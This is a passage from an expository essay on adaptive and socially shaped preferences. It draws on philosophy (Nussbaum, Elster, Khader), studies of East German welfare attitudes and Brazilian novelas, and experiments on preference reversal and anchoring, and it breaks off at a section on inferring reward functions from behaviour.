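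A social origin isn't enough to discredit a desire, though, as Nussbaum shows in discussing the American philosopher Richard Brandt. Brandt hoped to identify irrational desires by asking which ones would disappear if a person repeatedly reflected on the facts. He expected people to lose their disdain for garbage collecting and interracial marriage, because only their culture had taught it to them. Nussbaum agrees that an untutored child probably wouldn't look down on garbage collectors. But the child might also lack an aversion to cruelty, a concern for the poor and a love of free speech, so a rule that discarded every learned attitude would discard these too.

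The village in Andhra Pradesh raises the same problem. The women learned to be dissatisfied from a government programme, just as they had learned to expect nothing better from their earlier lives. Since other people influenced both attitudes, we can't choose between them by asking which one is free of social influence. We can choose by looking at the water itself, because dirty water makes people ill whether or not anyone has told them so.

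### Testing a preference by its cause, by reflection and by its results

Elster tests a preference by what caused it. If a person is free to do something and free not to do it, he says, necessity can't have shaped what they want. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. She gave this up in response to what she could actually do, as short people give up on professional basketball and children give up on flying like birds. The test makes all these changes suspect, though most people are better off for them. It can't rule out that necessity shaped Jayamma's preferences either, since she wasn't free to earn a man's wage, but it gives no reason to worry more about her than about Nussbaum.

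Elster treats it as a sign of autonomy when a person has many wants that they aren't free to fulfil. Nussbaum answers that it matters whether people want the things they have a right to, not how many such unfulfilled wants they have. Elster would need a theory of justice, she adds, to say what people have a right to.

The American philosopher John Christman (1991) proposed a test that relies more on the person's own judgement. Roughly, a desire is her own if she wouldn't object to how she acquired it once she considered its history, provided that nothing stops her from reflecting properly and she isn't deceiving herself. The singer passes because she can accept that she lost interest in opera because her voice wasn't good enough. Jayamma might object if she considered how her employer profited from her patience, but she might also say that this is how things are.

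Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman that shows why reflection may not help. A woman has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. A test that favours whichever desire she endorses would favour obedience, though her reluctance seems more independent. Friedman was criticising a simpler theory than Christman's, but a woman who learned to value obedience may also approve of the upbringing that taught her to. Christman can answer that her upbringing stopped her from reflecting properly. Somebody then has to decide what counts as proper reflection, and her own approval is no longer enough.

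Nussbaum instead asks whether the preference deprives the person of any central capability on her list. These are things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy and being safe from violence. A woman who accepts malnutrition loses something on the list, while one who gives up on opera does not. Serene Khader also bases her test on whether people flourish. According to a review of her *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she wants a definition that doesn't question the autonomy of oppressed people and that treats them as making reasonable choices among the options they have. For Khader, a preference is a problem if it is incompatible with basic flourishing, bad conditions helped to form it, and the person might well give it up under better conditions.

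This test separates the singer from Jayamma, which is hard to do with the other two. But it relies mostly on a view of what people need, and little on the history of the preference. Sen writes that undernourishment is bad for someone whether or not she has a view about her own welfare. If so, the women in Andhra Pradesh needed clean water regardless of how they had come to be content without it. Their history helps to explain why they didn't ask for it, and gives officials a reason not to wait until they do.

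### Bargaining within bad options

Several critics doubt that women like these had adapted their preferences. The philosopher Harriet Baber argues that the women in Nussbaum's examples never preferred their lives to better ones, and would have chosen better ones if they had known of them and been able to get them. Vasanti couldn't have her home without the violence. She may have ranked a safe home first, a home with a violent husband second, and no home third. If a safe home wasn't available, staying was consistent with that ranking and doesn't show that her preferences had adapted.

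A detail in Nussbaum's account fits this reading. Vasanti was especially inclined to put up with the marriage while she still hoped for children, before her husband had a vasectomy. After that, the marriage had less to offer her, so she could have decided to leave without any change in her preferences. Baber similarly argues that the women in Andhra Pradesh needed information about what they could get, and that nothing was wrong with their preferences.

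Uma Narayan (2002) makes a related argument about women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who veil and live in seclusion. The women resent some of the restrictions, but they value the respectability that seclusion brings and depend on families that expect it. Narayan describes them as bargaining with patriarchy. An observer who sees only the veil could mistake this bargain for what the women would choose if they could set the terms themselves.

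Nussbaum can accept much of this about Vasanti, who had always thought the beatings were bad. She also cites evidence from South Asia that women who live under oppression speak differently to people they trust, and often resist in secret. A worker at a kiln may keep quiet because she wants to keep her job, and outsiders can easily miss this. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinions about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that people often attributed adaptive attitudes to her. That is evidence of how observers interpret such a woman, and they could be wrong.

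Jayamma is a harder case for Baber. She would presumably have accepted equal pay if the owner had offered it, so she didn't prefer low pay. But she almost certainly noticed that men earned more for lighter work, and she didn't think it was wrong. More information about her options wouldn't obviously have changed that. Her preference for more money may have been intact while her belief about what women are owed had adapted. That belief matters in politics because people who don't think anyone has wronged them have less reason to protest. Sen argues that severe inequalities often survive because the people at the bottom come to accept them as legitimate.

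Some critics defend even preferences that really are adaptive. Donald Bruckner (2009) argues that many of them are rational and worth pursuing, and that people can distinguish these from the bad ones through their own appraisal. For example, a violinist who loses two fingers might come to love teaching. Her new desire came from a change in her options, but it would be foolish to tell her to distrust it. Baber adds that people who have acquired a taste for conditions we consider bad are typically better off getting what they now want.

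Bruckner's test works well for the teacher but less well for Friedman's obedient wife, whose upbringing also shaped the values she uses to appraise her desires. Baber may be right that a person gains when others respect the tastes she has now, but this doesn't make it wrong to offer her something else. A charity can give a woman the food she likes and also teach her to read, even if she has never asked for lessons.

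### Who decides

Anyone who calls another person's preference adaptive claims to know better than she does what is good for her, and may be tempted to overrule her. Alison Jaggar (2006) argues that Nussbaum consults women's desires but decides herself which are informed enough to count. A woman's agreement with the list of capabilities is taken as support for it, while her disagreement may be taken as a sign that she has adapted. Nussbaum had made a similar complaint about Epicurus's Garden, where a teacher could treat a pupil's disagreement as a symptom.

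Nussbaum has two replies. The first is that governments should aim to make people able to do things, but leave them free not to do them, so a woman with enough food may still fast. The second is that people's existing preferences deserve some weight in politics, though not all deserve equal weight. She notes that the women in Andhra Pradesh wouldn't choose to go back to their old way of living. This is better evidence than their earlier contentment because they have now experienced both ways of living.

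The women's testimony would be even stronger evidence if they hadn't been speaking as a group to a foreign visitor about a government programme. Their behaviour at home is more convincing. Nussbaum reports that they now keep flies off their food and wash more often, which they would have little reason to do if they were only being polite to her.

Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, criticises theories on which a person can be autonomous only if her social conditions meet some moral standard. Suppose officials may overrule only choices that aren't autonomous. These theories would then let officials overrule oppressed people's choices when they couldn't overrule anyone else's, so respect for autonomy would fail to protect the people who most need it. For example, officials could overrule the choices of a woman at the kiln because her employer underpays her.

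Adding an option is less risky than taking one away. If the kiln owner raises women's wages, nobody has to decide whether Jayamma had adapted her preferences or was only being careful. She can spend the money as she likes, and her choices will be better evidence of her values than her silence was. A law that forbids women to work at kilns that underpay them would also end the unequal wages, but if Jayamma had no other work, she would be unable to feed her children.

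## Preferences that moved with institutions: Germany after 1990 and Brazilian television

The women in Andhra Pradesh changed their minds about their water after a government programme, but Nussbaum had no similar village without the programme to compare them with. The division of Germany allows such a comparison between whole populations. In 1945 the Allies split the country along lines set by their bargaining and by where their armies stood, not by what Germans in either half wanted. People in the East then lived under communism until 1990, when they joined West Germany and came under its laws and welfare system.

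### East and West Germans

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, tested whether an economic system changes what people want from the state. They used stated preferences, which people report when asked, from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly survey of the same households. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people needing care. The five possible answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces", and the researchers counted the two most pro-state answers as support for state provision. They classed anyone who had lived in the East before reunification as eastern, including those who had since moved.

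In 1997, easterners were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than comparable westerners to support state provision, depending on who needed the money. The gap was 21 to 49 points among people born in 1930 or earlier, but only 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975, who had known communism only as children and young teenagers. Ageing doesn't explain this difference, since older westerners supported state provision less than younger westerners did.

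Easterners might simply have wanted the money, since their incomes were about a fifth lower and their unemployment rate was roughly double the western rate. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln therefore compared people with similar incomes, jobs, schooling and families, and then also allowed for how likely each household was to receive state benefits. The gap hardly changed. They next allowed for the money that Germany sends to its poorer regions, because even a well-paid person in a poor town gains from a school funded by the rest of the country. This explained about a quarter of the gap, on average. They attribute the rest to the effect of communism on preferences, though it would also include the effect of any unmeasured differences between the two groups.

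A belief taught under communism may explain some of the remaining gap. Easterners were 11 points more likely to agree that social conditions determine their possibilities in life. A person who believes this has a reason to want the state to help the poor. But when Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln controlled for answers to this question, the gap shrank only slightly. One survey question is a crude measure of what someone learned in forty years, but people may also have favoured state provision because they were used to it.

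Another explanation for the gap is that people who disliked state provision had left the East. About three million people moved from East to West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that if departures alone had produced the gap, each person's views should have stayed the same after 1990. But the gap narrowed by between 2.3 and 6.9 points from 1997 to 2002, and they estimate that about two-thirds of this came from individuals changing their answers.

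That reply shows that views could still change, but departures may still have contributed to the gap. Sascha Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) found that the area that became East Germany already had a larger working class before the war, and that the fifth of its population who fled were not typical of the rest. The age pattern doesn't rule this out either, because the oldest easterners in the survey had been adults when leaving was still possible, so departures would have affected their generation most.

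Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that if the gap between easterners and westerners kept closing at the same speed, it would disappear between 20 and 40 years after reunification. But they had data from only two years, and the convergence later slowed. In 2017, easterners were still almost 10 percentage points more likely to want the state to provide for the sick. Easterners who had answered in all three survey years showed no statistically significant movement toward westerners after 2002, and most of the further narrowing came from younger people replacing older ones. If the gap in support for state provision for the sick kept closing at the pace seen between 2002 and 2017, it would take about another century to disappear.

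Some of the 2017 answers came from people born in the 1990s, who had never lived under communism. Those with an eastern parent were more likely than those with western parents to want the state to support families and old people, but being born in the East made no clear difference. The comparison covered fewer than 900 people and found no reliable differences on the other three questions. Still, it suggests that a preference can outlast the institution that produced it because parents pass it on.

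### A television network spreads across Brazil

The German evidence is mainly what people said, though their votes are consistent with it. In 1998 the successor to East Germany's ruling party won about 20 per cent of the vote in the East and 1 or 2 per cent in the West. For Brazil, by contrast, *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) uses census data on how many children women had, but has no data on how many they wanted.

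Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government never adopted a policy to lower it, and for a time advertising contraceptives was illegal. Over the same decades, most of the country began watching the Rede Globo network's evening soap operas, or *novelas*. La Ferrara and her colleagues looked at 115 of them and found that 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21 per cent had one.

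La Ferrara and colleagues report that the novelas didn't explicitly discuss family planning, so if viewers learned to value small families from them, the scripts never stated that judgement. They also report that the small families were partly a convenience for the writers. A plot usually followed four or five families, and with six children in each there would have been too many characters.

Globo's signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Because it arrived at different times in different places, researchers can separate the network's effect from the general fall in births. Suppose one town gets the signal in 1980 and another in 1990. Between 1979 and 1985, yearly births per 100 women fall from 10 to 8.5 in the first town and from 11 to 10 in the second. Comparing each town with its own past accounts for their different starting levels.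 Births fell by 1.5 in the first town and 1 in the second, so the estimated effect of the signal is the difference, a reduction of half a birth per 100 women a year.

The method works only if births in the two towns would otherwise have fallen at the same speed. Globo reached richer areas first, where births might already have been falling faster. But governments often awarded broadcasting licences as political favours, which had no obvious connection with local birth rates. La Ferrara and her colleagues found no extra decline in births in the ten years before the signal arrived in each area. Neither the signal's future arrival nor its presence in neighbouring areas predicted how many children women were having.

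Econometricians have since found a weakness in this type of comparison. The calculation also uses places that got the signal early as a benchmark for places that got it late, which distorts the result if the effect grows over time (Goodman-Bacon 2021). In Brazil the effect appeared at once and stayed about the same size, so the distortion is probably modest.

The effect was small. According to Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), which quotes the final version of the study, Globo's signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 per cent of the average. An extra 1.6 years of schooling had a similar effect. At that rate, twenty years of coverage would mean about one fewer birth for every ten women. Conversable Economist attributes about 7 per cent of the total fall in fertility to the network. But these figures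 cover everyone within reach of the signal, including many people without a television, so the effect on those who watched was presumably larger.

Births fell most among poorer women and women with little schooling. They fell by 8 per cent of the average among women aged 25 to 34 and by 11 per cent among those aged 35 to 44, but didn't fall measurably among those aged 15 to 24. Women still had their first child at the usual age, but more of them stopped having children earlier.

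Television could lower births without changing what anyone wants, for example by giving couples something else to do in the evening. La Ferrara and her colleagues therefore looked for signs that the stories themselves had an effect. In a sample of 366 areas, they checked whether the twenty most popular names for newborns included the name of a main character from that year's novelas. The lists included one in 33 per cent of the areas with the signal and 8.5 per cent of those without. A rival network, SBT, relied on imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas, and its arrival had no significant effect on births. But SBT had a smaller audience, and the researchers call this part of their evidence only suggestive.

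East Germany provided a similar test because western television didn't reach some parts of it, mainly due to geography. Bönisch and Hyll (2015) found that East Germans who watched western channels had fewer children. As with the Fijian schoolgirls who wanted to look like the characters they watched, it is hard to tell whether viewers had gained a new desire or a new idea of how to satisfy an old one.

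### Changed tastes or changed circumstances

The American economist Samuel Bowles would call many of these preferences endogenous, meaning that they are produced by the institutions or markets in which people act. Economists usually take preferences as given and ask how people will respond to a new price or law. In "Endogenous Preferences" (1998), Bowles argued that this leaves out part of what institutions do. They influence whom we deal with, which behaviour is rewarded, what tasks we do each day and how children learn from adults, and each of these can change what we want. One of his examples comes from the sociologist Melvin Kohn, who found that people whose jobs let them make their own decisions tend to value independence in their children, while closely supervised workers put more weight on obedience.

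Bowles counts a change in behavior as a change in preferences only if it lasts beyond the situation that caused it. A shop assistant who is polite only while the manager is watching is responding to an incentive. But if she is also more polite to strangers on the bus after ten years in the shop, the job may have changed her preferences.

George Stigler and Gary Becker, economists at the University of Chicago, had defended nearly the opposite view in "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977). They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes, information and accumulated experience. They thought "her tastes changed" was too easy an explanation, since it can account for any behaviour after the fact.

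Stigler and Becker separated what people buy from what they ultimately want. In their theory, a person's utility is U(Z₁, Z₂, …), where each Z is something like health, musical enjoyment or social standing. People produce each Z from goods they buy, their own time and the skill they have built up. A woman who has listened to music for years gets more enjoyment from an evening at a concert than a beginner does, so she goes to more concerts. Stigler and Becker would say that her experience has reduced the time and money she needs for each unit of enjoyment and that U hasn't changed, although most people would say she had acquired a taste for music. Stigler and Becker treat advertising similarly, as something that changes what people believe a product will do for them.

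On Bowles's account, the novelas could have made Brazilian women want fewer children even if the women's incomes, costs and knowledge stayed the same. On Stigler and Becker's, a woman wanted comfort, standing and thriving children both before and after Globo arrived, but the novelas changed her beliefs about how many children would best achieve this. Both accounts predict fewer births, and they also fit the more detailed findings:

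| What happened in Brazil | If preferences changed | If beliefs about the options changed |
|---|---|---|
| Births fell most among women with little schooling | They knew few small families they could admire | They had few other ways to learn how small families live |
| Births fell more in years after a heroine rose in society | Viewers came to want a life like hers | Viewers concluded that small families get ahead |
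| The effect was stronger for women close to a heroine's age | They identified with her | Her life told them more about their own prospects |
| Imported programmes had no clear effect | Viewers didn't identify with foreigners | Foreign lives were a poor guide to life in Brazil |

The babies' names look like better evidence for Bowles, since naming a child after a character doesn't require learning anything about the cost of raising children. But Stigler and Becker explained fashion as a way of getting social distinction, and they could say that Globo changed which names conferred it. The speed of the effect slightly favours Stigler and Becker. If women had acquired a new taste over years of watching, the effect should have grown, whereas information can work as soon as it arrives. But a good story can also quickly change what somebody wants.

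More birth records wouldn't settle the matter, because they don't show why women had the number of children they did. A better test would be to correct the women's beliefs. Suppose the novelas lead a woman to think that small families become rich, so she stops at two children. She then learns that her neighbours with two are no better off than those with five. If she goes back to wanting five, the novelas had changed her beliefs about the options. If she still wants two, either her preference has changed or she has some other reason that the researcher hasn't found. Stigler and Becker could always propose one, such as a skill she has built up at running a small household, but an unobserved skill can explain any behaviour after the fact about as easily as an unobserved change of taste. This makes their thesis hard to refute, though they presented it partly as advice about where to look for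 explanations.

The two accounts differ on what we can infer about her interests from her choices. If her preferences stayed the same and she learned something true from the novelas, her later choice is the better guide to what she wanted even in 1970. If the novelas changed her preferences, her choice in 1970 was good evidence that she wanted six children then. She wasn't making a mistake that television later corrected, so we would need some other reason to prefer her later wish to the earlier one.

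Even without deciding between them, an observer can often predict what people will do next in the same place. Someone planning schools for a Brazilian town in 1979 could have predicted births well by extending the local trend, and would have been wrong by only about 5 per cent if Globo had arrived the next year. Using that town's birth rate for a city with different schools, jobs and television would have been riskier, even if the rate had been steady in the town. In Germany, the answers easterners gave in 1997 were a fair guide to their answers in 2002, but not to what they would have wanted if they had grown up in Hamburg.

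## Preferences that depend on how the question is asked: two bets and an arbitrary price

The German and Brazilian studies compared people in different places or years. A single person can also rank the same two things differently within an hour because a researcher has changed the question.

The standard demonstration uses pairs of bets. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male students which bet in each pair they would rather play. Here is one pair, with each bet's expected value (the average gain per play over many plays).

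| | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Win | $4, with probability 0.99 | $16, with probability 0.33 |
| Lose | $1, with probability 0.01 | $2, with probability 0.67 |
| Expected value | 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 | 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 |

The students chose the safe bet about half the time. After an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should want more for that ticket. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal.

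Although the expected values are so close, most of the students reported fairly strong preferences between the bets, and those preferences were just as strong when they later reversed them, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals. Carelessness doesn't explain them either, because careless people should reverse in both directions about equally often, and 83 per cent of the students never chose a long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet.

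Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods for the two tasks. Someone setting a price starts from the amount he could win and lowers it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough. He starts at $16 for the long shot, so his price ends up too high. The students' prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above expected value. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs, the size of the possible losses affected people's choices but not their prices, while the size of the possible wins affected their prices but not their choices.

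Later research casts doubt on part of this explanation. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people start at a number and move steadily away from it. Even so, the prices do seem to cause most of the reversals. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money, and found that most reversals came from setting too high a price on the long shot.

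### Attempts to remove the effect

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people might be more careful with real winnings. They took 14 men one at a time through long instructions, had them make every choice and set every price three times, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. Six men reversed at every opportunity and five did so sometimes.

The researchers then tried to persuade the men who had reversed their preferences to give consistent answers. A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic gives the answers of one student, who played for points. His long shot offered an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. His safe bet offered a 35/36 chance of winning 400 and otherwise lost 100. He chose the safe bet all three times, but priced the long shot higher, at 500, then 650, then 550. He priced the safe bet at 400 each time, even though that was the most he could win from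 it.

If he stands by these answers, he will keep losing points. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 550 points, which is what he said it was worth. He prefers the safe bet, so he swaps the long shot for it. The experimenter then buys the safe bet for 400, the price he set. He now has no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter can start again. Economists call this a money pump. Of the 11 men interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything.

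For *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) moved their experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. A professional dealer ran the game, and 44 people, including seven casino dealers, finished it using their own money. Chips were worth 5 to 25 cents, and the largest loss was $82.75. Players chose the safe bet 229 times and later priced the long shot higher in 185 of those cases, or 81 per cent.

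Gamblers might overprice long shots because they enjoy playing and don't want to sell. The casino game therefore also included bets that lose money on average, which players could pay to avoid. Someone who wanted to keep playing would offer little to avoid them. But in 76 per cent of the cases where players chose an unfavourable long shot over an unfavourable safe bet, they then offered more to avoid the long shot.

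The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed possible explanations, including confusion, lack of incentives, and students' suspicion of psychologists. They designed their experiments to rule these out, paying some students according to their decisions and others a flat fee. The students paid according to their decisions reversed their preferences more often than the others.

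| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| Students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| Students, real play | 56% | 11% |
| Las Vegas, favourable bets | 81% | 10% |
| Grether and Plott, flat fee | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, real money | 70% | 13% |

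Each percentage is out of the times people had chosen that bet. The effect is weaker for buying prices, probably because people who must pay for a bet are less inclined to overvalue it.

### A price from a social security number

The gamblers based their prices on the bets, but people may also base a price on a number that has nothing to do with the product. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) showed this in an experiment with 55 business students at MIT. The students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, they wrote down whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. They knew that they might have to buy one of the products at a price they had accepted.

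Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Psychologists call a number that shifts people's answers towards it an anchor. But more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. They seem to have known which product they preferred without knowing what either was worth to them in dollars.

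Because the students might have been guessing the market price of unfamiliar goods, the researchers switched to an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. They played people a sample and asked how much they would want to be paid to hear it again. People who had first considered a payment of 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and their prices rose in similar proportions. After nine rounds, the two groups' prices were no closer together.

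In another version, again with social security digits, people also ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding the milk has gone off. The anchor led people with high digits to demand more money for hearing the noise, but they didn't rank it as any worse than people with low digits did.

Ariely and colleagues think people start with a wide range of acceptable prices, and that their first decision within it becomes a precedent. A student who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine will offer more for a better one. She can satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference by remembering her earlier answers, even though the first was arbitrary.

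### How well the anchoring result has held up

The social security experiment was small, and attempts to repeat it have had mixed results. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes the main attempts. Bergman and colleagues (2010) tested 116 students in Sweden and found an effect for five of six products. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) tested 78 students in the United States and found no significant effect for any of six. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) failed to reproduce the result of the experiment with the unpleasant noise. Field experiments, in which people spent money in ordinary settings, have found weak effects or none.

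Fudenberg's team had used random numbers from a computer instead of social security digits and recruited people for a laboratory study instead of testing a class. Yoon and colleagues varied both features in new experiments. They found a clear anchoring effect, near the middle of the range of earlier results, but neither feature explained why those results differed so much. Whether the anchors fell among prices that people might plausibly pay did matter. They also found no sign that journals had created the effect by publishing only successful studies.

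*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results on every kind of numerical judgement, including guesses about facts. On average, people who saw a high anchor gave answers about 0.8 standard deviations higher than people who saw a low one, and the effect remained large after correction for publication bias. But it was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number and when people had money at stake. The original experiment with the business students had both a random anchor and money at stake.

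An irrelevant number can therefore change what people offer to pay, but not reliably, and the threefold difference for the keyboard isn't representative of the effect's usual size. The evidence for preference reversal is stronger. Collins and James (2015) note that reversals persisted when Grether and Plott changed the method, although later experimenters have made them less common.

### Elicitation effects and taught desires

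An elicitation effect occurs when a person shows a different preference only because the choice or question is put differently. It arises when someone answers, whereas social construction shapes what they want beforehand. We can find an elicitation effect by asking the same person in different ways. To find out whether a desire was taught, we compare the answers of people with different upbringings who were asked in the same way.

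A desire can be taught and still not depend on how the question is asked. The dinner guest who believes that a grown man needs three platefuls will take a third plate, rank three above two, and pay for the extra helping if he has to. East Germans' support for state provision likewise showed in both their survey answers and their votes. But Lichtenstein and Slovic's students had not been taught that long shots are worth more than safe bets, or they would have chosen the long shots as well as pricing them higher.

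How a question is asked could have a lasting effect on what people value. Ariely and colleagues played people three different noises and suggested a different payment for each. Those who saw 10, then 50, then 90 cents asked for 45 cents to hear the third noise again, while those who saw the same amounts in reverse asked for 63. The first suggestion influenced them more than the latest one. A shop's first price might similarly set a customer's expectations for years, and the shop would then have helped cause a stable valuation. But the experiment lasted about 25 minutes, so it can't show that this happens.

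### Whether the preference was there before the question

In "The Construction of Preference" (1995), Slovic argued that people often have no ranking ready when someone asks for one, so they build one on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent. A request for a price makes people think about money, so the $16 prize counts for more. In "Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value", Ariely and colleagues go further and report that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it.

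Few researchers think people construct every preference this way. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes a common middle position, that people construct their preferences when they are new to something. This fits the business students, who nearly all knew they wanted the keyboard more than the trackball but had probably never put a price on either.

Plott proposed in 1996 that people have underlying preferences but discover them through practice. On his view, people act on impulse when a task is unfamiliar, and come to choose consistently after repeated decisions with real consequences. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback, inside and outside markets. According to Collins and James, Grether and Cox made reversals less common. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's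 education, not gender*, found that an anchor had more influence on the wages demanded by people with less education and less experience of paid work. Plott would expect this, though people with more education differ in other ways too.

Practice can also make people consistent without revealing a preference they already had. Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight people bid against one another for payment to listen to the noise. Over nine rounds, bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that started from different anchors stayed apart. The average payment was 59 cents in the high-anchor groups and 8 cents in the low-anchor groups. An observer who saw only one group might have thought its members were discovering what silence was worth to them. Plott could reply that nine rounds is very little practice, but to support his view he would need to show that, with more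 practice, people who start from different anchors end up at the same price.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer think economics doesn't need to settle this. In "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008), they argue that choices are the only data that can confirm or refute an economic model, because such models don't describe what goes on in people's minds. In their view, when economists call an option better for someone, they mean only that he would choose it. Gul and Pesendorfer could treat selling a ticket and picking a bet as two different choices, and look for a model that predicts both.

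This is a reasonable way to predict behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who must act for someone else. Suppose a friend wants to give the student one of the two bets as a present. The student would choose the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot, and Gul and Pesendorfer's definition gives the friend no reason to trust one answer over the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic warned against inferring people's utilities from bids or choices for this reason, and the warning also applies to the ratings that companies use to train chat models.

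### Counting only what holds across frames

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule in "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009). They define a frame as a feature of the situation, such as the wording of a question, that may affect what someone chooses but shouldn't affect our view of what is good for him. Their rule ranks X above Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available, whatever the frame.

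If we treat choosing and pricing as two frames, the rule doesn't rank the student's two bets, because he ranked the safe bet higher when he chose and the long shot higher when he set prices, so the friend may give him either bet.

A stricter application shows how much the experiment leaves out. A selling price is a set of choices between a bet and various sums of money. The student never priced the long shot below 500 points, so he would keep it rather than take 450. He would sell the safe bet for anything from 400 up, so he would take 450 rather than keep it. He also chose the safe bet over the long shot every time. Together, these answers imply a circular ranking, with the long shot above 450 points, 450 points above the safe bet, and the safe bet above the long shot.

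Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule can't produce a circle if we know what the person would choose from every set of options. Suppose the student were offered the long shot, the safe bet and 450 points all at once. If he took the long shot, he would have chosen it while the safe bet was available, so the rule would no longer rank the safe bet above it. Either of the other choices would remove a different ranking from the circle. The experimenters never made this offer, so we don't know which ranking the rule would drop.

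The rule does rank the keyboard against some amounts of cash. Suppose a student would pay at most $20 after thinking of a low number and at most $50 after thinking of a high one. Under the rule, she is better off with the keyboard than with any sum below $20, and better off with any sum above $50 than with the keyboard. The rule gives no ranking for amounts in between, so a university couldn't use it to decide whether to spend $35 on a keyboard for her or give her the cash.

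Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard choices that a person made by misunderstanding his options. Their example is an American visitor to London who looks the wrong way and steps into traffic, which isn't evidence that he wanted to be hit. We could argue for discarding some of the bettors' prices on the same grounds. One man told Lichtenstein and Slovic that he "wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29", his odds of winning, when he set a price. If we discard his price, we judge which bet he prefers by his choice alone. But we would be relying on what he said about his own thinking, and Gul and Pesendorfer wanted economists to do without that kind of evidence.

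A taught desire can easily pass this test. A woman brought up to put her husband's wishes before her own may give that ranking however the question is asked, without misunderstanding any of her options. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would then count her ranking in full.

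## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has used Romeo's death to criticise revealed preference theory. Romeo finds Juliet in a tomb, takes her for dead and drinks poison because he prefers death to life without her. An observer who didn't know that he thought she was dead might infer that he preferred death to life with her, which he could have had by waiting. Hausman concludes that choices depend on both beliefs and preferences, so an observer can't work out someone's preferences without assuming something about what the person believes.

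An economist could answer that Romeo's options should be described as he saw them, as poison or a life alone. But this requires knowing what Romeo believed, and Samuelson wanted a theory that started from purchases and needed no such facts.

Amartya Sen raised a different objection in "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973) and "Rational Fools" (1977). He thinks people sometimes act on a commitment, such as a promise or a rule of fairness, even when they would rather do something else. In one of his examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this is unfair and says he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got the apple he would have chosen.

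Sen's answer depends on why the first boy would have taken the small apple. If he would have enjoyed seeing his friend eat the large one, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he wanted the large apple and would have given it up only because he thought he should. An observer who saw him take the small one would have inferred that he preferred small apples.

Hausman disagrees with Sen about this case. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he uses "preference" for a ranking based on everything the person considers relevant, including duties, so a boy who takes the small apple out of fairness does prefer to take it. The disagreement is partly about what the word means, but a ranking that reflects the boy's duties is a poor guide to which apple a third person should give him, because his duty to be fair to his friend may no longer apply.

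### From choices to numbers

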